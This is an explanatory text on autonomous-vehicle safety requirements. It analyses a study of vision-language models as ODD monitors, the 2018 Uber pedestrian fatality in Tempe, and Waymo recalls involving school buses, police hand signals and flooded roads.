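To monitor a detailed ODD, a car would need to recognise a very large number of conditions, and training a separate detector for each would take a lot of work. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general vision-language models could recognise these conditions instead. The models accept a picture and written instructions, so developers can change the definition of a condition by rewriting the text. Several of the researchers work at Volkswagen.

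The test set contains ten pictures for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, types of road, weather and problems such as signs that are hard to read. It leaves out pedestrians and vehicles, for which good detectors already exist. Each picture clearly shows one main condition, which the model had to name. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall, at 0.73, or a miss rate of 27 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.72, and the weakest of the four models 0.45.

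The wording of the instructions made a larger difference than the choice between the two best models. When GPT-4o received all 232 conditions in one list, it found 40 per cent. It found 59 per cent when the researchers divided the list among five prompts, for signs, markings, weather, scenery and problem conditions, and 73 per cent when they added detailed reasoning steps to these prompts. The figure fell to 22 per cent when the model had to identify the type of road first and then choose among conditions typical of it, apparently because a mistake in the first answer ruled out the right choice in the second.

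Ünal and colleagues consider 0.73 insufficient for a sensor that works alone in a vehicle. The figure may even overstate how well the models would do in a vehicle, since most of the pictures show daylight and the researchers selected them for clarity. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Ten pictures per condition are also too few to determine which individual conditions a model recognises reliably enough.

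They obtained much better results on Mapillary Vistas, an existing collection of street pictures with fewer and more common categories. Gemini found 97.7 per cent of the objects, but 29 per cent of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2 per cent, and 18 per cent of its reports were wrong. The researchers prefer GPT-4o because each false report could make the vehicle stop or hand over control needlessly, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

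False reports become a bigger problem when the condition is rare. Suppose a monitor checks every kilometre of motorway for a closed lane, and one kilometre in 1,000 has one. If the monitor recognises 98 per cent of closures and wrongly reports a closure in 1 per cent of open kilometres, it will raise about 11 alarms in 1,000 km, of which ten are false. At 130 km/h, the driver would receive a needless request to take over about every 46 minutes. A driverless taxi would instead respond to each alarm by slowing down, leaving the motorway or asking remote staff to look at the pictures.

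The developers could require several detections in a row, as in the breakdown for the pedestrian, but the car travels 36 m for every second it waits. They could also reduce the number of closures the monitor has to find by itself. Ünal and colleagues recommend using the models to check routes before the drive, when a person can correct the mistakes. Such a check might reveal a closed ramp that is missing from the schedule, but the car would still have to recognise cones that somebody put out afterwards.

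## A pedestrian outside a crossing: the Uber collision in Tempe, 2018

City streets bring cars close to pedestrians, who do not always use crossings. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. KPBS (2019) names her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

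*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the software's output to a tenth of a second. Uber allowed tests in Tempe by day and night, but only on mapped routes, at up to 72 km/h, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The road was dry and lit, and nothing blocked the view, so the car was inside its ODD.

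### From first detection to impact

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 71 km/h. With the delay and braking values used earlier for a car, it would have needed about 60 m to stop. The lidar then produced all the later classifications, in which "other" means an unknown object:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
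|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

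The lane widths in the report suggest that Herzberg was walking from left to right at roughly 1.7 m/s. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software never predicted that she would enter the car's path. It then planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, when the car was about 22 m away, that was no longer possible, and the software judged a collision imminent.

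The car did not brake for Herzberg. After a one-second delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h. The car had slowed slightly, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

### The assumption about crosswalks

Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its goal, meaning what objects of its class usually do, such as a vehicle or bicycle following its lane. The software gave pedestrians outside a crosswalk no goal because, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes that failure, too, to the lack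 of a crosswalk, although the design it describes could classify people as pedestrians anywhere.

The assumption matched the law better than people's behaviour. Arizona law required pedestrians to use a crosswalk. The nearest was 116 m away, and signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing, but the reservation also had decorative brickwork that looked like a path. The city later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day along about 150 m of the road, though a nearby concert had probably raised the numbers.

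Uber also knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters. It therefore expected them to handle a situation that it had left out of the software's design.

Gauerhof and colleagues also assumed that people cross only at pedestrian crossings, but they wrote the assumption down, so a reader can object to it.

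Herzberg was already about 3 m into the road when the radar detected her, so a requirement to assume that anyone on the roadway may continue across it would have covered her. A broader requirement to expect every pedestrian to step into the road would not work, because the car would brake for people waiting at the kerb.

### The discarded motion history

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the software had to treat the object as stationary or predict its path from the goal assigned to its new class. The software changed Herzberg's class at least seven times in 5.6 seconds.

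The information this discarded could have been used to predict the collision. Her positions 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before the impact were enough to estimate her speed across the road. At 1.7 m/s, she would be in the car's path from about 3.4 to 4.6 seconds after the second position, and the car would reach her after about four seconds. At the second position, the car was still about 80 m away, so it had room to stop.

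The missing requirement is that an object's earlier positions must remain available for predicting its path when its class changes. Engineers can test this without defining "pedestrian" by replaying a recorded track with different class labels and checking that the estimated speed stays the same.

The discarding rule may have been meant to prevent unnecessary braking. If the lidar fails to separate a pedestrian from a parked car beside them, the earlier positions may belong to the car. Software that keeps those positions could calculate a sudden sideways movement that never happened and brake for it. A requirement to keep the history therefore also needs a rule for deciding when two measurements come from the same object.

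Fixing only one of the two gaps might not have saved Herzberg. A new crossing goal for pedestrians would not have applied while the software classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. Keeping her tracking history would have helped only if the software had given it enough weight. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had classified her as a vehicle for long enough to use some of that history, and it still predicted that she would follow the left lane.

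### Why a detection score looks good here

The radar detected Herzberg when she was still well beyond the car's stopping distance, and the system tracked her until the impact. A test that checks only whether the function reports an object would therefore have recorded no miss.

A stricter test would also require the right class. It would have counted an error here, but that error would barely have changed an average over thousands of pedestrians. Some annotation rules might even accept "bicycle" for a person pushing one. An average also doesn't show the order of the errors. Suppose two functions each classify a pedestrian as a vehicle in five of ten images and as "other" in the remaining five. The first changes its answer once, after the fifth image, and the second changes it with every new image. Both have the same score, but in Uber's system the first would have lost the pedestrian's history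 once and the second nine times.

Testing the path prediction separately can miss this too. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* points out that a prediction method in a complete driving system receives errors from the detection software before it, so running it there differs from running it on a stored dataset. If each stored track keeps the same label throughout, the rule for changed labels never applies.

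PKL, which compares plans made from the real objects with plans made from the detected ones, could have revealed the problem, because a steady "pedestrian" label might have led the software to predict the crossing. The test data would have had to include somebody crossing away from a crosswalk. The number of class changes per object would have been an easier warning sign to measure.

### One second without braking

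The delay in braking before the impact was also part of the design. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to increase its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told the NTSB that the delay was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms.

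The car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 m in that second. After that, the software would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. This would almost never be possible with a real obstacle that stayed in the path, because avoiding it had already required braking beyond those limits a second earlier.

Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. Under Uber's limits, deceleration took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Based on the recorded speeds, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to an estimated 50 to 60 km/h. With the faster increase in deceleration that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been roughly 40 km/h.

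### The operator, the factory brakes and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system as the probable cause, not any of the above. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds to one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the collision.

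The operator was alone because Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB attributed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators to this inadequate safety culture. The contributing factors it listed also included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of drugs.

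The Volvo had its own emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The factory brake avoided the collision in 17, by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. However, a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, also ended with either no collision or a much slower one.

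The NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes, and criticised Uber for having too little protection against them. That is a fair way to judge a test programme. The same two software gaps would matter far more in a driverless taxi, because it has no operator.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the collision and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. The software could now predict a pedestrian crossing the road at any point, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. Volvo's automatic emergency braking stayed on. Each car carried two operators and a camera that raised an alarm if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB reported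 that Uber had planned some of these changes before the collision.

Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the collision. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 m, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This simulation shows that the changes worked for the case that had prompted them, but not how the software would handle other people in unexpected places.

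Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it had tested the change only at speeds up to 40 km/h. At that speed, a car stops within 21 m instead of 60 m, so it has to react to far fewer distant objects. The lower speed restricted the ODD and may have contributed as much to safety as the new software did.

### Objects without a class

UL 4600, a later US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires developers to write a safety case. According to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the safety case must credibly argue that the system will detect and classify relevant objects, but the standard does not prescribe a detection method. UL also states that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria and does not cover road testing, so it would not have applied directly to Uber's test drives. Developers must also decide which objects are relevant. If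 they assume that nobody crosses outside a crosswalk, they can leave out the same people that Uber did, unless a reviewer questions the assumption.

In their published accounts, developers no longer assume that pedestrians cross only at crossings. Waymo (2021) lists a worker who steps out from behind a truck into the middle of the street at night among the common situations in cities like San Francisco. Kapania (2025), an engineer at the driverless-car company Motional, writes in *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?* that a pedestrian at the edge of a road may be about to jaywalk. He wants predictions to use observed movement as well as the layout of the road.

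A car's software has to estimate where an object is going even when the object fits no class, because a car cannot follow the factory truck's rule of stopping for anything nearby. At 72 km/h, the car would need more than 9 m clear on each side to allow for someone walking at Herzberg's speed, and city streets rarely have that much space.

Aurora (2021), which develops driverless trucks, acknowledged that perception systems can struggle to categorise objects they have not seen before. In January 2026, Aurora's *Seeing with Superhuman Clarity* described a second perception layer, called the Remainder Explainer, for objects that don't fit a category such as "car" or "pedestrian". Waabi's *TriO* instead predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. Its examples include an excavator, fallen cones and an open car door. In principle, a forecast of occupied space can continue even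 if the object's class is uncertain.

Software can also consider several classes for an object, such as a 50 per cent chance that it is a bicycle and a 40 per cent chance that it is a pedestrian, and predict a path for each. The car could then slow down even if only the path for the less likely class led into its lane. But the same caution could make it slow down for a plastic bag blowing across the road, so developers still need a way to recognise things that the car can safely hit.

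## Robotaxis in cities: school buses, police signals and flooded roads

Unlike Uber's test car, Waymo's taxis have nobody behind the wheel. In spring 2026 they were making more than half a million trips a week in ten large cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Three of the company's recalls concern a school bus letting children out, a police officer directing traffic and a flooded road. An engineer could write a sensible one-sentence requirement for each situation, and a car could meet it and still do the wrong thing. The draft requirements that follow are illustrative, not Waymo's.

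### Stopping for a school bus and staying stopped

When children get on or off an American school bus, the driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Traffic in both directions usually has to wait, because children may cross the road. A first draft might be:

> The car must stop for a stopped school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for school buses, then drove on while the buses' signals were still active. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software also had a rule to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes concluded that a waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car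 on to make way. Both rules are reasonable, but the software wrongly put making way for the bus ahead of staying stopped.

The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which had new software by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The draft also ignores the direction from which the car approaches. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation before the recall, a car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the left side. The stop arm is on the left, so the bus may have hidden it at first. The car also passed the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the driver can see them. The draft doesn't mention this arm. A repaired version might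 be:

> If a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing or either arm extended, and the law requires traffic in the car's position to wait, the car must stop before reaching the bus or the area where children may cross. It must wait until the lights have been off and both arms folded for three seconds. If the car cannot tell whether the signals are active, it must assume that they are. It must not move to make way for the bus while it is waiting.

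To follow the law on stopping for school buses, the car also needs to know the local rule and recognise what counts as a divider, because many states exempt oncoming traffic on a divided road.

The three seconds allow for the flashing. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and a lamp appears lit in one image out of five. If the images were independent, the lamp would appear dark in ten consecutive images about 11 per cent of the time, but in 30 consecutive images only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But when a lamp flashes regularly, the images aren't independent. A lamp that gives a very short flash exactly twice a second stays in step with the camera, so every flash may fall between two images, in which case the car has to rely on the arms.

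### Violations after the software update

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo installed the update over 12 days that month, so some of these cars may still have had the old version. That can't explain a violation on 19 December, when a car slowed but didn't stop completely while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes the video of that violation and reports that Austin's bus cameras recorded at least 22 violations that school year, seven of them with children visible.

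A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an employee in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms.

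The repaired requirement makes the car wait when it is unsure, but doesn't specify whether the car may rely on an answer from remote staff. Engineers could add a rule that remote staff may always lengthen the wait, but may shorten it only if the car's sensors detect no extended stop arm. But remote staff could then no longer free a car that has mistaken an advertisement on a parked bus for a stop sign.

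On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had completed the update.

A majority of violations after the update doesn't by itself show that the update had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. If there were ten violations in those two months and 11 in the following twelve, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had dropped by more than 80 per cent. The 11 would still show that the remedy was incomplete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, although a car can pass a bus illegally without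 receiving a citation.

### An officer hidden by traffic

For police officers, a first draft might be:

> The car must obey the hand signals of a police officer who is directing traffic.

On 8 May 2026, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did, according to two summaries of Waymo's recall filing, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. AutoSpies reports that the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

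The draft requirement doesn't cover those moments, because the car could see no signal to obey. They need not be short. A lorry 20 m long that crosses at 15 km/h blocks a line of sight for about five seconds, and a slow queue can block it for much longer. A fixed waiting time is therefore a poor solution. The requirement has to say how long an instruction lasts:

> After an officer signals it to stop, the car must wait until that officer or a colleague signals it to go. The instruction still applies if the car loses sight of the officer. Without a signal to go, the instruction ends only if the car has had a clear view of the officer's position for ten seconds and nobody is directing traffic there. The car may then enter the intersection only if it can see that no vehicle is approaching, including from behind obstructions.

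The specification therefore has to cover memory, which also mattered in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. The perception function has to report "officer present but hidden", which a list of currently visible objects can't express. The last sentence of the draft deals with the other vehicle, because a car shouldn't drive into an area it can't see, even if it has correctly determined that the officer has left.

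Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, also asks what the car should do if somebody who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light, or if an officer directs it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car could obey a signal to stop from anyone, but a signal to go only from somebody it recognises as authorised, because a wrong stop usually causes only a delay, while a wrong start can cause a crash. But then any passer-by could trap a taxi and its passenger by holding up a hand. The perception function also has to determine whom a signal is for, because an officer who stops one street usually waves another through at the same time.

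Waymo completed its software update for this problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times, six months after the crash.

### Water of unknown depth

For floods, an engineer might start with a rule that works for nearly every puddle:

> If the car detects standing water in its lane, it must slow down.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 cars and concerned only faster roads. Waymo doesn't explain this restriction in the filing, but a car that stops for every wet patch on a fast road risks being hit from behind.

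Whether the car can cross a flooded road depends on the water's depth, which its cameras and lidar don't measure directly. With the delay and braking values used earlier for a car, it needs 49 m to stop from 64 km/h. At that distance, the line of sight from a camera 1.4 m above the road meets the water at an angle of only 1.6 degrees, and the image shows mostly reflections.

A detailed map can help, because still water has a level surface. Suppose the road falls by 4 per cent towards a dip. If the water begins 15 m before the lowest point, it is 60 cm deep there. A puddle 10 cm deep would begin only 2.5 m before it. The calculation fails if the flood has washed away part of the road, and it says nothing about how fast the water is flowing. A repaired requirement could allow for this uncertainty:

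> The car must not enter water unless it has established that the water is at most 10 cm deep along its whole path and is not flowing across the road. Until then, it must approach slowly enough to stop before the water's edge. If it cannot establish the depth, it must treat the road as closed.

Slowing down was therefore a reasonable first step for the Waymo car. It could have used the extra time to estimate the depth or to stop. The 10 cm limit is illustrative, and a real limit would depend on the car.

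The car could also have avoided the road. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reported that two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio on the day this happened there. A warning covers a large area and can't show which street is under water, but a map can show which streets have dips.

### Perception failures and decision failures

In most of these incidents, the car had apparently detected the important object:

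| Incident | What the car detected | What then went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses before the update | The bus, for which it stopped or began to stop | The software gave priority to making way |
| School bus on 12 January 2026 | A possible school bus, with doubts about its signals | A remote employee gave the wrong answer |
| Other school buses after the update | Unknown | Unknown |
| Police officer | The officer, until traffic hid them | The instruction to stop apparently lapsed |
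| Flood | Water that might be too deep | The car slowed but did not stop |

Testing the perception function alone, for example by counting missed buses, would probably have revealed little about the first row. The third row is harder to judge. After the December violation, Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the school district to collect data on various light patterns. This suggests that Waymo saw room to improve how its cars recognize the lights, but doesn't prove that the cars in question had missed them.

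The division also depends on how engineers define the perception function's output. When the officer disappeared, the function failed if it has to report everyone who is present, but not if it only has to report visible people. The flood is also hard to classify. The software had identified the water as possibly impassable, which suggests a wrong decision, but a depth estimate of 60 cm might have made the car stop, and Waymo left the cause field blank in its filing. Waymo's report to NHTSA on the freeway work zones leaves the same question open.

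A specification has to state what the perception function reports when it is unsure and what the planning software must do with that report. Otherwise, both can meet their requirements and the car can still drive into a flooded road.

### Six layers of a city street

A city speed limit shortens the stopping distance, but many of these difficulties remain. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, describe traffic with a six-layer model from the research project PEGASUS, the same kind of model that Felske and colleagues extended for farms. The three authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks. The following table applies the layers to the recalls:

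| Layer | Examples in a city | Part in the recalls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road layout | Intersections, narrow streets, dips | Dips where water collects |
| 2. Signs, signals and rules | Traffic lights, stop signs, traffic law | The duty to wait for a school bus |
| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks, closed streets | An intersection under police control |
| 4. Moving objects | Cars, cyclists, scooters, pedestrians | Buses, children, officers, crossing traffic |
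| 5. Environment | Rain, darkness, low sun | Heavy rain |
| 6. Digital information | Maps, radio messages | Flood warnings, answers from remote staff |

Each incident involves more than one layer. A school bus is a moving object, but it works like a red traffic light while its lights are flashing. The officer is a person who can overrule a traffic light. The flood came from both rain and the shape of the road. Developers could list every item in each layer correctly and still miss all three problems, because the meaning of one item depends on another.

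Layer 4 also needs a wide field of view, even at moderate speed. A car travelling at 40 km/h takes 3.3 s to stop. A cyclist at 5 m/s covers 16 m in that time, so the car has to watch for cyclists up to 16 m to each side of its path. In a city, that area usually includes pavements, parked cars and side streets.

Parked cars can hide children from a robotaxi. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off and suffered minor injuries. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* gives the car's speed as about 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. With the values used earlier for a car, it would need 11 m to stop from that speed. To stop in time for a child who appeared 6 m ahead, it would have to be travelling at about 19 km/h or less.

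NHTSA is investigating that collision. According to Head Topics, the question is whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. To be more cautious there, the planning software would need information that a list of detected objects doesn't include, namely which areas the sensors can't see and that children are likely to be behind the parked cars.

### Turning left and taking turns

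The ODD defines where a system may drive, but not what it must be able to do there, as Shinde and colleagues point out. They therefore list 21 behaviours, eight of them for cities:

- Obeying traffic lights.
- Obeying stop signs.
- Giving way.
- Keeping to speed zones.
- Avoiding pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at crosswalks.
- Making protected turns, with a signal phase of their own.
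- Making unprotected left turns.
- Negotiating intersections.

Engineers make a behaviour testable by adding conditions and limits, such as rain and a minimum gap to oncoming traffic for a left turn. Shinde and colleagues combine each behaviour with the conditions in all six layers to produce families of test scenarios. With only five possible states per layer, the eight urban behaviours would give 8 × 5⁶, or 125,000, combinations.

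The urban list has no separate entries for school buses, hand signals or floods, and the response to emergency vehicles appears only under highways. Shinde and colleagues call the list illustrative, so these omissions aren't errors, but they show that a list of behaviours can be as incomplete as a list of conditions. For example, an engineer could place the school bus under "giving way" and still forget that the car has to keep waiting.

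They rate the unprotected left turn as the most demanding of the 21 for safety. The car has to find a gap in oncoming traffic without a green arrow, check the near and far crosswalks, follow the traffic light and coordinate with oncoming drivers who are also turning left. If the turn takes five seconds, an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 69 m, so the perception function has to detect it from at least that far away. That is more than twice the detection distance for a pedestrian in the lane, which is the 31 m the car needs to stop from 50 km/h. Driving more slowly doesn't help and can make the task harder, because a slower turn needs a longer gap.

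Some of the rules are also informal. Shinde and colleagues distinguish traffic law, which engineers can largely test, from behavioural norms such as courtesy and predictability, which are harder to specify. If four cars reach a four-way stop at the same time and each gives way to the car on its right, nobody moves. Human drivers settle this with a wave or by edging forward. A robotaxi would have to recognise a wave, or at least notice that the other cars aren't moving, and make its own intention clear.

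During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 by hand, and one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes, according to Head Topics. A factory truck can stop whenever its software's confidence is low, because the site operator can keep its route clear. In a city, a stopped car may block an ambulance, so the specification also has to cover stopping.

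### Restrictions that a taxi service could accept

Waymo could remove some of these difficulties by narrowing the ODD:

| Difficulty | Possible restriction | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | No driving at pick-up and drop-off times | School trips at other times |
| Police directing traffic | Detours around planned events | Accidents and power cuts |
| Floods | No roads with dips during flood warnings | Floods without a warning |
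| Children behind parked cars | Low speed near schools and double-parked vehicles | Children in other streets |
| Unprotected left turns | Routes with right turns or green arrows | Detours into streets with other hazards |
| Many kinds of road user | Streets closed to other traffic | Hardly any taxi service |

The Austin school district asked for the first restriction. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would comply. The violation on 12 January happened at 7:55 a.m., so Waymo was evidently still driving in Austin when buses were collecting children.

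If the restriction applied for 90 minutes twice a day on 180 school days, it would cover only 540 hours a year, or about 6 per cent of the time, but those hours include part of the morning rush, when many people want a taxi. A ban only on streets with school bus stops would disrupt less service where stops are few. However, school buses stop on so many residential streets that some passengers could no longer reach their homes.

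The restriction for floods disrupts service less because it applies only in bad weather and to certain roads. Waymo introduced a version of it on the day of the incident. It doesn't require a sensor that measures water depth, but a car already on the road when a warning arrives still has to get away safely.

The last row differs from the others because it would require access control. A city can close a street to cars, but it can't usually keep pedestrians, cyclists and children out of the places where people want to take a taxi. The operator can restrict where and when its own cars drive, but it can't restrict who else is there.

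### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars may injure fewer people than human drivers do. Rivers reports the company's claim that they have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians in its December 2025 statement announcing the school-bus recall. The Los Angeles Times later gave a factor of 13 for crashes involving pedestrians, based on company data over 170 million miles (about 270 million km).

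All these figures come from Waymo, and the news stories that repeat them cite no independent assessment. Waymo must report certain crashes to NHTSA, as it did after the collision in Santa Monica, which makes it harder to leave out an injury. The human crash rate used for comparison is more open to dispute, because it requires an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same streets at the same times, including unreported ones.

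A twelvefold difference is nevertheless too large to dismiss easily. If human drivers would have had 84 crashes that injured a pedestrian and Waymo's cars had seven, chance could explain a count of seven for any true average between about three and 14. Even 14 would be 83 per cent fewer than 84. For human drivers to have had fewer of these crashes than Waymo's cars, the estimate of 84 would have to be more than 12 times too high.

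Because deaths are so rare, they support a much weaker conclusion. By the 3/n rule, even if a fleet had no deaths in 270 million km, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million km. The US traffic average is roughly 0.8, so this wouldn't yet be enough to show that the fleet was safer by this measure.

A robotaxi fleet can have a low injury rate even if its specification has gaps. A computer doesn't drive drunk or look at a phone, which makes every trip safer, while the gaps matter only in particular situations. In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles (3.2 million km) a week, according to NHTSA. The 12 citations for passing school buses fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per two million kilometres. There were certainly more violations than citations, but none of those linked to the fault led to a collision, so they don't affect the injury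 rate.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin were ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo believed that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, but judging that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed.

But an average over all pedestrians can hide a higher risk to a small group. If the seven injuries in the example became eight because a car hit a child beside a school bus, the total would still be 90 per cent lower than for human drivers. The law gives these children special protection because they may run into the road without looking, and a regulator can insist on that protection however low the average risk is.

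A crash record is also specific to the software that produced it. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the release that made them drive on past school buses came in August. If somebody had specified that the car must stay stopped, a test in which it had to wait a full minute behind a bus with flashing lights might have revealed the fault before the release.
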